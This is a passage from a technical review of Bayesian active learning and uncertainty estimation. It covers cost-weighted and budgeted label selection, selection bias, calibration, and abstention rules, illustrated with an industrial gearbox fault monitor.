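The best record to label is the one whose label is expected to reduce this cost the most. A label is only valuable if it could change what the operator does. Suppose that stopping the gearbox costs 1 unit, running it with a fault costs 50, and the probability of a fault is 1%. The operator should keep running it, at an expected cost of 0.5. One label might change the probability of a fault to 1.9% or 0.1%, with equal chance. The operator would keep running the gearbox in both cases, and the average expected cost would still be 0.5, so this label is worth nothing. Another label has a one in ten chance of raising the probability of a fault to 10%, and otherwise lowers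 it to zero. At 10% the operator would stop the gearbox, at a cost of 1, so the average expected cost falls to 0.1.

Finding the best action for every possible label of every record can take too long when there are many possible actions. Huang and colleagues prove that the calculation simplifies for a broad family of losses, called weighted Bregman divergences, because the best action is then a weighted average that needs no search. The family includes squared error and the log score. With the log score and equal weights, the method reduces to EPIG. With a cost weight for each class, it becomes

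EPIG_w(x) = E[ m H[p_w(y* | x*)] − m′ H[p_w(y* | x*, x, y)] ]

Here p_w is the predictive distribution after multiplying each class's probability by its weight and rescaling, and m and m′ are the average weights before and after the label arrives. If a fault has a weight of 50 and a healthy gearbox a weight of 1, a 2% chance of a fault becomes a weighted probability of about 50%. The record's uncertainty rises from 0.098 to 1.37, so resolving it becomes about 14 times as valuable. The amount of computation is nearly the same as for EPIG, because both use the same joint probabilities.

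Putting the weights into the network's training instead would also change the predicted labels of the candidate records, so the acquisition function would score those records based on labels that the specialist is unlikely to give.

In the first test, the team fitted a one-dimensional curve and weighted errors at high values much more heavily than errors at low ones. They started with three measurements, chose 25 more, and repeated the process 25 times. For squared error, the counterpart of EPIG is the expected reduction in variance, which also has weighted and unweighted versions.

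| Selection method | Average squared error | Average weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.92 | 343 |
| Unweighted variance reduction | 0.34 | 107 |
| Weighted variance reduction | 1.59 | 72 |

Each method did best on the loss it targeted. The weighted method did worse than random selection on plain squared error because it took almost no measurements in the low part of the curve. An engineer who misjudges how much different errors matter may therefore end up with a less accurate model than random selection would have produced.

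The pattern was the same on real measurements of concrete, yacht hulls and house prices. In three classification tasks, on vehicle outlines, satellite images and spoken vowels, the team gave two classes a weight of 50 and the others 1. Weighted EPIG chose more examples of the two heavily weighted classes and reduced the weighted loss.

These results are encouraging for safety work, where errors are rarely equally serious, but all the models were Gaussian processes or random forests. A neural network's approximate posterior may be less reliable, particularly in the rare cases that receive the most weight. The method also considers only the effect of the next label, and somebody still has to decide how much worse one error is than another.

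### Labels that cost different amounts

The methods so far treat every label as equally expensive. Opening a gearbox in a workshop costs far less than opening one at the top of an offshore wind turbine, and a technician who has travelled to the turbine can inspect its neighbour for very little more. Morato, Andriotis and Khademi (2025), in *ConBatch-BAL*, therefore add a budget to BatchBALD. They look for the batch with the highest joint score, subject to

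c(x_1, …, x_n) ≤ c_max and n ≤ n_max

where c is the total cost and n is the number of records. The cost of one record can depend on which records are already in the batch, as it does when a technician travels between sites. Finding the best batch under such a constraint is too hard to do exactly, and the 63% guarantee may no longer hold, so the team proposes two approximate strategies.

The greedy strategy repeatedly takes the most informative record that the remaining budget can cover. The dynamic threshold strategy also caps each record's price at the remaining budget divided by the number of places left in the batch. With a budget of 100 and ten places, the first record can cost at most 10. If it costs 4, the next can cost up to 96/9, or about 10.7. A record costing 60 could enter the batch early under the greedy strategy, but only after most of the places were full under the threshold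 strategy. Both strategies need about as much computation as BatchBALD, because computing the joint score still takes most of the time.

Morato and colleagues tested the two strategies on aerial photographs of buildings in Rotterdam. An inspector has to travel between the buildings in each batch. One dataset has about 6,000 buildings in two energy-efficiency classes, and the other has about 17,000 in seven architectural types. A large pretrained network condensed each photograph into a list of features, and the team retrained only a small dropout classifier on those features. To reach the highest accuracy targets, the strategies needed 20–43% fewer rounds of inspection than random selection on the first dataset and 50–80% fewer on the second. Without a distance limit, the inspector would have travelled about 25 km per batch, but a 2 km limit gave similar accuracy.

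The threshold strategy failed when the team gave each district its own price, from 1 to 100 units. Many of the most informative buildings in the energy dataset were in the most expensive district, and the price limit excluded most of them. With a budget of 101 units per batch, the threshold strategy did worse than random selection, while the greedy strategy did well by buying fewer but more informative labels. Rare faults in industry may also be most informative where inspections cost most, so a rule that spreads the budget evenly is risky.

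Morato and colleagues compared their strategies mainly with random selection, so it is unclear how much of the saving a simpler rule would achieve, such as dividing each record's score by its cost. They suggest that the savings were smaller for buildings than for digits because the building data were noisier, which made it harder to distinguish gaps in the network's learning from information missing from the photographs.

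## What selective labelling does to accuracy, calibration and testing

Researchers who test an acquisition function usually have labels for the whole pool, so they can compare several methods and repeat each run. An operator can do neither without the extra labelling that active learning is meant to avoid. Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023) call this the validation paradox in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*. Operators therefore have to rely on results from other people's data.

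### How well the savings hold up

Lüth and colleagues tested whether such results carry over to other datasets. They compared random selection with entropy, BALD, BADGE and Core-Set, which picks images that cover the pool evenly. They configured each method on three versions of the CIFAR photographs, then ran it unchanged on skin-lesion photographs and on the MIO-TCD traffic-camera images. On most datasets they started with 5, 25 or 100 labels per class.

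Better training settings might have produced some of the gains that earlier papers credited to active learning. After the team tuned the learning rate, weight decay and data augmentation, a network reached about 44% accuracy with 200 labelled images, where an earlier study had needed 1,000. With tuning, even random selection beat the published results of several recent active learning methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But the fivefold reduction in training images overstates the saving, because tuning uses labels too. The team set aside five validation labels for every starting label, so a ten-class task that starts with 50 training labels needs another 250 for validation. With 200 training images, the network had therefore used 450 labels in total.

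Active learning still helped, most of all on imbalanced data. If a class makes up 0.5% of the pool, 200 random labels contain one example of it on average, and a method that favours unfamiliar images can find many more. The team also gave every class equal weight in the test score, so extra examples of a rare class had a large effect on that score. A fault monitor needs similar scoring.

BADGE never did worse than random selection, but BALD did on MIO-TCD when the network started from self-supervised features, which it had learned from unlabelled images. According to Lüth and colleagues, nobody could have predicted this failure from the datasets on which they had finalised the methods.

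*Bayesian active learning for production, a systematic study and a reusable library* (Atighehchian, Branchaud-Charron and Lacoste, 2020) had earlier tested BALD on the same traffic images. It used a network pretrained on a large set of photographs and looked at two difficult classes, bicycles and single-unit trucks. The network learned to recognise both sooner with BALD than with random selection, and it got no worse at recognising cars, which make up half of the images. The two studies used different networks, label counts and scores, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But an operator who had read only the 2020 study would have expected BALD to improve results, when it might have made them worse.

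### Small starts, large batches and wrong labels

The first acquisition scores come from a network that has trained only on the starting set. With five examples per class, its uncertainty estimates can be unreliable, and active learning may then do worse than random selection. Researchers call this the cold start problem. Lüth's well-tuned networks mostly avoided it. On CIFAR-100, however, BALD with self-supervised features did worse than random selection when it picked 500 or 1,000 images at a time. With batches of 50 it only matched random selection, so the extra computation brought no benefit in that setting.

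Atighehchian and colleagues also found that BALD did worse with large batches. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 labels, its log score was 0.59 for batches of 50 and 0.77 for batches of 2,000, against 0.71 for random selection (lower is better). By 20,000 labels, even the largest batches did better than random selection. Stopping the network's training too early also made BALD worse than random selection, a risk for anyone who shortens training to keep the specialists supplied with records. Scoring only a random quarter of the pool made scoring about three times faster without worsening the results.

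To imitate mistakes by annotators, the team shuffled a share of the training labels.

| Labels shuffled | Labels acquired | BALD | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| None | 20,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

With 10% of the labels shuffled, BALD had no advantage over random selection at 5,000 labels, but at 20,000 labels its lead was slightly larger than on clean data. The noise therefore hurt BALD mainly when there were few labels, and an operator with a small budget may have to stop labelling before BALD helps.

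Entropy worked better with wrong labels than BALD did, which is odd because BALD is supposed to avoid noisy records. One likely reason is that the team spread the wrong labels at random over all the images, which left no especially noisy region for BALD to avoid. A specialist's mistakes would probably cluster on ambiguous vibration records, and this experiment doesn't test that case.

Self-supervised pretraining generally improved the network in Lüth's experiments, but it shrank active learning's gain over random selection. If the pretrained features already separate the classes well, almost any small set of labelled examples will place the decision boundary roughly correctly.

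When Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on all the training data for one set of science questions, accuracy rose only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the choice of which examples to label could hardly have mattered. They therefore tested active learning on a task with more to learn, in which the model sees a plotted curve and picks its equation from four options. Training on all the data for that task raised accuracy from 67.3% to 96.6%.

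The experiment started with ten labelled plots, added ten per round and retrained the low-rank adapter from scratch each time. Bayesian adapters selected plots with BALD, and ordinary ones used entropy. Every Bayesian method except Laplace had a better log score than the ordinary adapters. This is encouraging for tasks with few labels, but the two groups differed in both how they chose plots and how they made predictions, so averaging the predictions may account for much of the gain. Because the comparison is between BALD and entropy, it also can't show how many labels either saves over random selection.

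### When selection biases the model

Actively chosen records do not resemble the pool they come from, which violates an assumption of most statistical methods. Suppose the loudest 10% of gears have a fault rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of 0.5%, so that 2.45% of all gears are faulty. An inspector who opens 50 loud gears might find 10 faulty ones. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the fault rate is then Beta(11, 41), whose mean of about 21% is nearly nine times the true rate for the plant.

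The mistake is in the model, which uses one fault rate for all gears. A model with separate rates for loud and quiet gears would give Beta(11, 41) for the loud ones and correctly leave the quiet ones at Beta(1, 1), because nobody has opened a quiet gear.

The same reasoning works for any model that is correct and exact. Let q_m be the probability that the acquisition rule picks record x_m, given the pool and the data D_{m−1} labelled so far. For weights w, the probability of the whole sequence of choices and labels is

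∏ q_m(x_m | D_{m−1}) p(y_m | x_m, w)

The rule depends on past data but not on the true weights, so q_m does not contain w. It multiplies the probability of every weight setting by the same number and cancels when Bayes' theorem rescales the total to one:

p(w | D_M) ∝ p(w) ∏ p(y_m | x_m, w)

The engineer would have got the same posterior if they had chosen the same records in advance, so it needs no correction. MacKay dismissed the bias for this reason in 1992.

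The cancellation fails if the choice of what to label depends on something that isn't in the model's data. If a technician picks gearboxes by their sound but doesn't record it, the choice carries information about faults that the formula leaves out.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, point out that MacKay's argument assumes a well-specified model. If no weight setting is right, the posterior concentrates on the one that best fits the labelled records, so the result depends on which records were labelled. For example, a straight line fitted to a gentle curve will follow whichever end has more measurements. Approximate posteriors have a similar weakness even when the model is right. A mean-field Gaussian can't match the exact posterior everywhere, and the choice of records affects where it fits well.

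### Reweighting the selected records

Farquhar and colleagues correct the bias by giving each record a weight based on its chance of selection. For a pool of N records, of which the engineer labels M, let L_m be the loss on the mth labelled record. The corrected estimate of the average loss is

R = (1/M) Σ v_m L_m

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

At step m, N − m + 1 records are still unlabelled. If the rule draws uniformly from them, q_m = 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. The more likely the rule is to pick a record, the smaller that record's weight. For a fixed model, the weighted estimate is right on average.

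Every unlabelled record must have some chance of selection, so the engineer cannot always take the one with the top BALD score. The engineer can instead turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, or pick at random some of the time. Suppose the engineer labels 100 records from a pool of 1,000, taking the top record 90% of the time and drawing uniformly otherwise. For the first label, the top record gets a weight of 0.10 and any other record gets 9.1. Roughly ten random labels would then account for about 91% of the total weight. The estimate is unbiased, but it is about as noisy as one from a random sample of ten.

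When the model was a straight line, training with the weights brought it close to the line that labelling the whole pool would have produced. The team also trained a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters on handwritten digits, with unbalanced classes and some wrong labels. The weights removed the bias from the estimated loss without adding variance, but networks trained with them did slightly worse on test images than networks trained without them. In a version with Monte Carlo dropout, the weights made little difference.

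Farquhar and colleagues explain this with a second bias. A flexible network fits its training records better than new ones, so the training loss is too low. Actively chosen records are harder than average, which makes the loss too high. In the digits test, the two biases were similar in size and partly cancelled, and the correction removed only one of them.

*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that almost all work on active learning for neural networks ignores the bias introduced by selecting which data to label. Ignoring it may do little harm when training a large network, although the evidence comes from small greyscale images. The correction is worth making for linear models, which are still common in engineering.

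### Choosing labels to improve calibration

Most acquisition functions aim at accuracy or information and leave calibration to chance. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, select the records on which the network seems worst calibrated. For an unlabelled record x with predicted probabilities h(x), they estimate the calibration error as

‖ Σ_i k(h(x), h(x_i)) y_i / Σ_i k(h(x), h(x_i)) − h(x) ‖

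The sums run over the labelled records, and k is large when two records have similar predictions. The method looks up labelled records to which the network gave similar probabilities and checks how often each condition occurred. If the network assigns a 90% probability to healthy, and only 60% of those records were healthy, the gap is 30 percentage points. The method selects the records with the largest estimated error and breaks ties in favour of the least confident prediction.

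The team ran each method with ten random seeds. These are the results at the end of labelling:

| Dataset | ECE, random | ECE, BALD | ECE, calibrated sampling | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, BALD | Accuracy, calibrated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 93.2% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.103 | 0.092 | 0.081 | 87.6% | 88.9% | 90.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.200 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 77.9% | 80.8% | 81.9% |
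| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.261 | 63.8% | 65.9% | 67.0% |

Selecting uncertain records with BALD or the new method produced better-calibrated networks here than random selection did, perhaps mainly because the networks were more accurate. But a calibration error of 0.261 on CIFAR-10 is still too large for an operator to use the probabilities as they stand. If the error is all overconfidence, the network's average confidence is about 93%, while its accuracy is 67%.

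Bui and colleagues also compared their method with temperature scaling, which did worse on both accuracy and calibration. However, a fifth of the labelled records had to be held out to fit the temperature, and those records also came from active selection. A small random validation set would have made the test fairer.

The method comes with a guarantee that if the network's average calibration error on the selected records is at most ε after training, the error on the rest of the pool is also at most ε, and the error on new data is only slightly larger. The proof relies on the selected records being the worst calibrated in the pool. That is true when the method selects them, but it may well not be true after the network has trained on them to improve their calibration, so I would not put much weight on the guarantee.

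### Faults that the network calls healthy

Suppose one record in a thousand comes from a gearbox with a cracked tooth, and the network has not been trained on any labelled example of this fault. If two equally probable weight settings give such a record fault probabilities of 0.5% and 1.5%, its BALD score is about 0.0013 nats. A record given probabilities of 95% and 5% scores 0.495 nats, about 375 times as high, so it is chosen for labelling ahead of the cracked-tooth record, which the specialist never sees.

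The monitor makes the same error in service. It gives a 1% chance of a fault, and any alarm threshold low enough to catch the fault would also stop many healthy gearboxes. More rounds of labelling don't help, because each round starts from a network that still hasn't been trained on a cracked tooth.

The more elaborate selection rules have much the same weakness. If a rule draws records in proportion to their BALD scores and the average score is 0.05, cracked teeth turn up almost 40 times less often than in a random draw. Bui's calibration estimate also misses them. It compares a cracked-tooth record with labelled records that also scored 99% healthy, and nearly all of those were healthy, so the estimated error is close to zero.

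In *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions*, Jung, Salehi and Schmeink (2026) show the effect on a toy problem with several separate class boundaries. They chose ten points per round for 20 rounds. Selecting the least confident predictions refined one boundary but missed two others, which left accuracy at 77%. Random selection reached 86%, and K-Centers, which spreads its choices across the data much as Core-Set does, reached 94%. They also report that running K-Centers before BALD reached the same performance with up to 12% fewer labels. Spreading the choices would help with cracked teeth only if the network's features separate them from healthy gears, and a network that has never been trained to tell them apart may not have such features.

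A random audit avoids this dependence on the network. The operator draws records uniformly from the pool and has a specialist label them, whatever the model predicts. If a fault type has frequency f, the chance that n random labels include at least one example is

1 − (1 − f)^n

For f = 0.1% and n = 3,000, the chance of finding at least one example is about 95%, compared with 26% for 300 labels. At ten minutes per record, 3,000 labels take 500 hours of a specialist's time, which could easily exceed what active learning saved. A single example is also not much to train on. For a 95% chance of at least five, the operator needs about 9,150 labels.

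These numbers assume independent records. Three thousand minutes of vibration data from ten gearboxes provide far fewer than 3,000 independent chances to find a cracked tooth. If one gearbox in a thousand has the fault, the audit has to cover about 3,000 gearboxes, and few operators own that many. The specialist must also be able to recognise the fault, which may require opening the machine, and an audit of past records cannot find faults that have not happened yet.

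Adding a few randomly chosen examples to each labelling batch is much cheaper but gives weak protection. If 100 of 1,000 labelled examples are chosen at random, the chance that those 100 include a fault type that occurs in 0.1% of cases is less than 10%.

### Testing on records that nobody selected

An operator also needs labelled records to measure how well the monitor performs. The records already labelled through active learning give a biased estimate. They include too many difficult cases, so the error rate usually looks too high, as it did in Farquhar's digits test. They may also include no cracked teeth, in which case the test cannot reveal missed cracks, the most dangerous errors.

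*Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues, 2019) reviewed ways of estimating a classifier's performance during active learning and found none reliable, which makes it hard to know when to stop labelling. The simplest remedy is to set aside a random test set before selection begins and keep it out of training. Even then, an operator who checks the same test set after every batch and stops at the first good result will tend to stop on one that is good by chance.

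Reweighting is more useful in testing than in training. A finished model can't overfit to its test records, so correcting the selection bias doesn't leave behind an opposing bias from overfitting. Farquhar and colleagues recommend their weights for this purpose. The engineer can then choose test records deliberately and still get an unbiased estimate. Jannik Kossen and colleagues developed this approach in 2021 and called it active testing.

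Farquhar and colleagues prove that the ideal rule draws each record with probability proportional to its loss. Each draw's weighted loss then exactly equals the pool's average loss, because the weight is inversely proportional to the loss. In practice the engineer doesn't know a record's loss before seeing its label and has to predict it.

If the prediction comes from the model under test, the cracked tooth is a problem again. The model's predicted log loss on that record is about 0.056, while the true loss is 4.6. The rule will therefore rarely draw the record, and will give it a very large weight when it does. Most tests will contain no cracked tooth and give a result that is slightly too good, but occasionally a test will include one and its loss estimate will be much higher. The estimates are correct on average over many tests, but the operator runs only one test.

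If the rule can never draw a record, the corrected estimate leaves out that record's share of the loss. For a fault with a frequency of 0.1%, that share is 0.0046. This change in the average log score would be too small to notice, even though the monitor misses every cracked tooth.

### Conformal intervals after active selection

Conformal prediction needs held-out records that are exchangeable with the new ones, and active selection breaks that condition. Suppose a network predicts the temperature of a bearing that runs steadily 90% of the time and is starting up the other 10%. The network's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 4 °C in steady running and between 0 and 20 °C during start-ups. With a large random calibration set, the 90% interval is about ±3.9 °C and covers 90% of new records.

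If an acquisition function fills half of the calibration set with start-ups, the interval grows to ±16 °C, which covers 98% of new records but is too wide to be much use. If the function avoids start-ups because the network is wrongly confident about them, the interval shrinks to ±3.6 °C and covers only about 83% of new records, while the operator would still believe that it covers 90%.

Weights can repair this too. In the set with too many start-ups, each start-up record should count for 0.2 and each steady record for 1.8, which brings the interval back to ±3.9 °C. The engineer must know the selection probabilities, and none of them can be zero. Active learning complicates this because each choice depends on earlier labels, so the records are no longer independent. Bui and colleagues cite Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024), who argue that conformal guarantees exist for any data distribution.

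Calibrating on a separate random sample is easier. The network can then train on records chosen in any way, as long as the engineer never uses active selection to choose the calibration sample and new records come from the same source as that sample. Coverage is an average over all records, so the intervals can miss every case of a fault type that makes up 0.1% of records while overall coverage falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

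## Turning uncertainty into a decision to act, stop or ask a person

Even an operator with well-calibrated fault probabilities still has to decide what to do about each one. The standard approach compares expected costs. Suppose that stopping a gearbox for inspection costs €2,000 and running it with a fault costs €500,000. If the probability of a fault is p, running costs 500,000p on average, so the operator should stop when

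p > 2,000 / 500,000 = 0.4%

A network that reports only the most probable condition would raise an alarm far too late. At a fault probability of 10%, it would still report "healthy", even though running the gearbox would have an expected cost of €50,000.

The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty does not affect this choice. If two equally probable weight settings give fault probabilities of 0.1% and 0.7%, the average is 0.4%, and the expected costs are the same as if both had given 0.4%. The split matters when the operator can gather more information before deciding.

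### Calibration near the threshold

An average calibration error of one percentage point would be excellent on the image benchmarks, but it is two and a half times the 0.4% threshold for stopping. If the monitor gives a 0.2% chance of a fault to records with a true fault rate of 1.2%, the operator keeps running at an expected cost of €6,000 when stopping would have cost €2,000.

The tester therefore has to check calibration among records with stated probabilities close to 0.4%, which takes many labels. If 4 of 1,000 such records are faulty, the observed rate matches the stated one, but with a uniform prior the 95% credible interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.0%, so the true rate could justify either action. With 40 faults in 10,000 records, the interval would still run from 0.29% to 0.54%. Few plants have 10,000 labelled records in total, let alone that many near the threshold.

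The costs are estimates too. If a missed fault costs €1 million, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

### Asking a specialist

Operators often have a third option, which is to have a specialist examine the record. Suppose a review costs €300, the gearbox runs no extra risk in the meantime, and the specialist recognises nine faults in ten and never raises a false alarm. The expected cost of a review is then

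300 + p(0.9 × 2,000 + 0.1 × 500,000) = 300 + 51,800p

Specialist review is the cheapest of the three options when p is between about 0.07% and 3.3%. Above 3.3%, the operator should stop the machine without asking, because the specialist might miss the fault. With a perfect specialist, review would be the cheapest option up to 85%.

A monitor that scores one record a minute produces 1,440 a day, but a specialist might have time to review only 20. Compared with the cheaper of running and stopping, a review saves about €150 at a fault probability of 0.1%, €1,490 at 0.4% and €660 at 2%. The specialist should therefore see the records near the threshold first. The records with the highest fault probabilities don't need a review, because the machine should stop anyway.

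How much a person can help depends on the source of the uncertainty. A specialist can help a lot if the network has never trained on a fault that people recognise easily. If the vibration signal is ambiguous, a specialist who sees only that signal will do little better than the network, so someone has to open the gearbox or add a sensor.

### Abstention and the risk–coverage curve

When a model abstains, it withholds its prediction and a person or a fallback system decides instead. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model predicts, and selective risk is its average loss on those inputs. Suppose a network makes 40 errors on 1,000 test records, and the 100 most uncertain records contain 30 of them. If the network abstains on those 100, coverage falls to 90% and selective risk falls from 4% to 10/900, or about 1.1%.

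Repeating this for every possible cut-off gives the risk–coverage curve. Testers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. They can also rescale the area so that the best possible ordering of the records scores 0 and a random ordering scores 1. A network that scores 0 abstains on the right records first, but its predictions could still be poor.

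If every abstention has a fixed cost, the best rule is to abstain whenever the expected loss of predicting exceeds that cost. The loss has to reflect what errors cost the plant. If one record in a thousand is faulty, a monitor that calls every record healthy has a selective error rate of 0.1% at full coverage. At €500,000 per missed fault, its errors cost an average of €500 per record.

### The best score depends on the task

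*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that abstaining, detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing which examples to label each have a different optimal score for epistemic uncertainty, so no single measure is optimal for an operator who needs all three.

They start by splitting the expected loss T of the model's prediction for an input x:

T(x) = A(x) + E(x)

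A, the true aleatoric part, is the expected loss of the best possible prediction, which uses the true probabilities. E, the true epistemic part, is the regret, the extra loss caused by the model's imperfections. For an exact Bayesian model under the log score, the posterior average of the regret equals the BALD score.

Paplhám and colleagues give the example of two images. The first is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the classifier correctly gives 50% to each, so the aleatoric uncertainty A is 0.69 nats and the epistemic uncertainty E is zero. The second is certainly a cat, but the classifier gives it only 55%, so A is zero and E is 0.60 nats. The classifier should abstain on the first image before the second if the goal is to reduce its total loss, but on the second if the goal is to reduce its regret.

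| Task | Best score for ranking the inputs |
|---|---|
| Abstain to reduce total loss | A + E |
| Abstain to reduce regret | E |
| Detect unfamiliar inputs | How common the input is among unfamiliar data, divided by how common it is in the training data |
| Choose the next label | Expected fall in the retrained model's average loss over all inputs |

The score for detecting unfamiliar inputs does not depend on the model's errors. A record from a new gearbox may be unlike any training record and still be easy to classify. The score for choosing which records to label depends, as EPIG does, on predictions across all inputs, so a record with high regret can be a poor choice to label if nothing like it will occur again.

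To see how much the choices differ, the team built a one-dimensional problem in which they knew every quantity exactly. One region had a rapidly oscillating curve with little noise, another had few training points, and a third was very noisy. Each score selected 20% of the inputs. The two abstention rules shared only 26% of their combined selections. The rule for reducing total loss shared at most 1% with any rule for detecting unfamiliar inputs or choosing which inputs to label.

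### Limits on risk and regret together

An operator might want the model to handle as many records as possible while keeping both the average loss and the average regret on those records below fixed limits. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule is to accept an input when

(1 − λ)A(x) + λE(x) ≤ τ

for some weight λ between 1/2 and 1 and some threshold τ. The theorem assumes that average risk and regret are finite and that ties between inputs have probability zero.

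The proof attaches a price to each limit, a for risk and b for regret. Accepting an input adds one unit of coverage and costs a(A + E) + bE. The model should accept it when

aA + (a + b)E ≤ 1

Dividing by 2a + b makes the two weights add up to one and gives the rule above, with λ = (a + b)/(2a + b). Aleatoric uncertainty counts only towards the risk limit, while epistemic uncertainty counts towards both, so the epistemic weight is always at least as large as the aleatoric weight.

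If only the risk limit matters, b is zero and λ is 1/2, and the rule is a threshold on total uncertainty. If only the regret limit matters, λ is 1. If the two limits are weighted equally, λ is 2/3 and the two images score 0.23 and 0.40, so the classifier abstains on the misjudged cat first. The order of the two images reverses when λ is about 0.54.

For dangerous machinery, it is natural to limit total harm, whatever its cause. This requires only a threshold on total uncertainty, so the two kinds of uncertainty don't need to be separated. Limiting regret makes more sense when specialists are scarce, because they then receive the cases in which a better prediction is possible. But the theorem uses the true values of A and E, which nobody knows for a machine in service, so the rule works only as well as the estimates of them.

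### Fourteen methods on data with repeated labels

Measuring regret requires the true probabilities, which one label per record doesn't reveal. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used image collections in which several people had labelled each image, and treated the spread of their answers as the true probabilities. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. The DCIC collection has eight real datasets, including images of plankton, trees and farm animals, and APPA-REAL has several guesses at the age of each face.

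MCML's *One Toolbox for Many Kinds of Uncertainty* (2026) presents probly, a software library for comparing about 20 methods under one procedure. The team used it to test fourteen methods. These are the results for seven of them on CIFAR-10, using each method's epistemic estimate as the score. An evidential network outputs a distribution over the class probabilities in a single pass. DDU measures how densely the training data surround an input in the network's internal features.

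| Method | Detecting unfamiliar images (higher is better) | Active learning accuracy | Ordering by risk (lower is better) | Ordering by regret (lower is better) | Unscaled regret area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 0.902 | 83.1% | 0.495 | 0.478 | 0.136 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 67.3% | 0.479 | 0.438 | 0.156 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.872 | 77.5% | 0.506 | 0.476 | 0.191 |
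| Evidential network | 0.861 | 80.7% | 0.058 | 0.153 | 0.814 |
| Dropout at rate 0.1 | 0.834 | 78.6% | 0.573 | 0.540 | 0.197 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.831 | 62.3% | 0.380 | 0.375 | 0.175 |
| SWAG | 0.822 | 79.8% | 0.288 | 0.246 | 0.112 |

The deep ensemble was the best of the fourteen methods at detecting unfamiliar images and at choosing which images to label (active learning), but it was seventh at ordering images by risk and eighth at ordering them by regret. DDU was second at detection and second to last at active learning. The evidential network was best at ordering images by both risk and regret, so an engineer who looked only at the rescaled scores would have picked it, but its predictions were so poor that its unscaled regret was the highest of all.

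Each method retrained its own network, so the active learning column partly reflects how well the method trains a network. An ordinary network trained on randomly chosen images reached 77.6%, about the same as last-layer Laplace.

Rank correlations across all the methods show the same disagreement. A correlation of 1 means the methods rank in the same order on two tasks, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

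| Data | Regret and detection of unfamiliar images | Regret and active learning | Regret and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 for similar images, 0.04 for very different ones | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| DCIC, median | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 for similar images, 0.47 for very different ones | −0.08 | 0.92 |

Random variation between training runs is an unlikely explanation. On CIFAR-10H, the method rankings from two runs of the regret test had a correlation of 0.93. The DCIC medians exclude three datasets on which the runs disagreed.

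Choosing which DCIC images to label by their true regret gave results close to random selection or worse, and ordinary scores from the same network did better in 79 of 81 comparisons. On the age data, though, true regret beat random selection. A monitor that correctly identifies its own errors may therefore still need a different score to decide what to label.

*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) also reports that the best measure depends on the task. Mutual information was best for detecting unfamiliar images, while epistemic measures derived from right-or-wrong loss were best for active learning. In the 2026 benchmark, the advantage in active learning was small or absent. With a deep ensemble, for example, the right-or-wrong measure gave 83.4% instead of 83.1%.

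An uncertainty score can be useless for abstention if it uses the wrong component of uncertainty. When Paplhám and colleagues counted each prediction as right or wrong, ranking predictions by last-layer Laplace's epistemic estimate scored 0.981, which is practically random, while ranking them by its total uncertainty scored 0.315 (lower is better). The same change improved dropout at rate 0.1 from 0.922 to 0.336. Total uncertainty is therefore the better starting point for an operator who wants a network to abstain where it is likely to be wrong.

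All of these data are images, and disagreement among annotators only approximates the true probabilities. Fifty people can agree on an image's label and still be wrong. Vibration records rarely have labels from more than one person, so disagreement usually can't be measured for them.

### Whether the two uncertainties can be separated

So far, both estimates have come from the BALD formula, in which the score is the epistemic part and the entropy subtracted to get it is the aleatoric part. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) identifies incoherencies in both measures and questions whether total uncertainty is simply the sum of the two.

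The epistemic score can be low even when little is known. Before opening any gears, the gear inspector has a uniform prior over the fault rate, so the average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. The entropy averaged over all possible fault rates is 0.5 nats, so the formula counts most of the uncertainty as aleatoric and only 0.193 nats as epistemic. Two weight settings that predict 95% and 5% have a higher epistemic score, 0.495 nats, although the inspector who has seen no gears is arguably more ignorant.

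*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested the split on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For all twelve methods that produce both estimates, the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.78, and for some it reached 0.99, so images with a high value on one estimate usually had a high value on the other. On CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve methods had correlations of at least 0.93.

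Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so networks learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45 and attribute the rest to the formulas. They reduced the correlation to 0.15 by pairing an ordinary network's uncertainty with a detector that measures distance from the training data. But they had tuned the detector on the same kind and strength of image corruption used in the test, and its advantage disappeared on stronger corruption.

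They also tested how well each method's uncertainty could identify wrong answers on familiar images. Most methods scored within 0.014 of an ordinary network, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A posterior therefore seems to add very little to abstention in familiar conditions.

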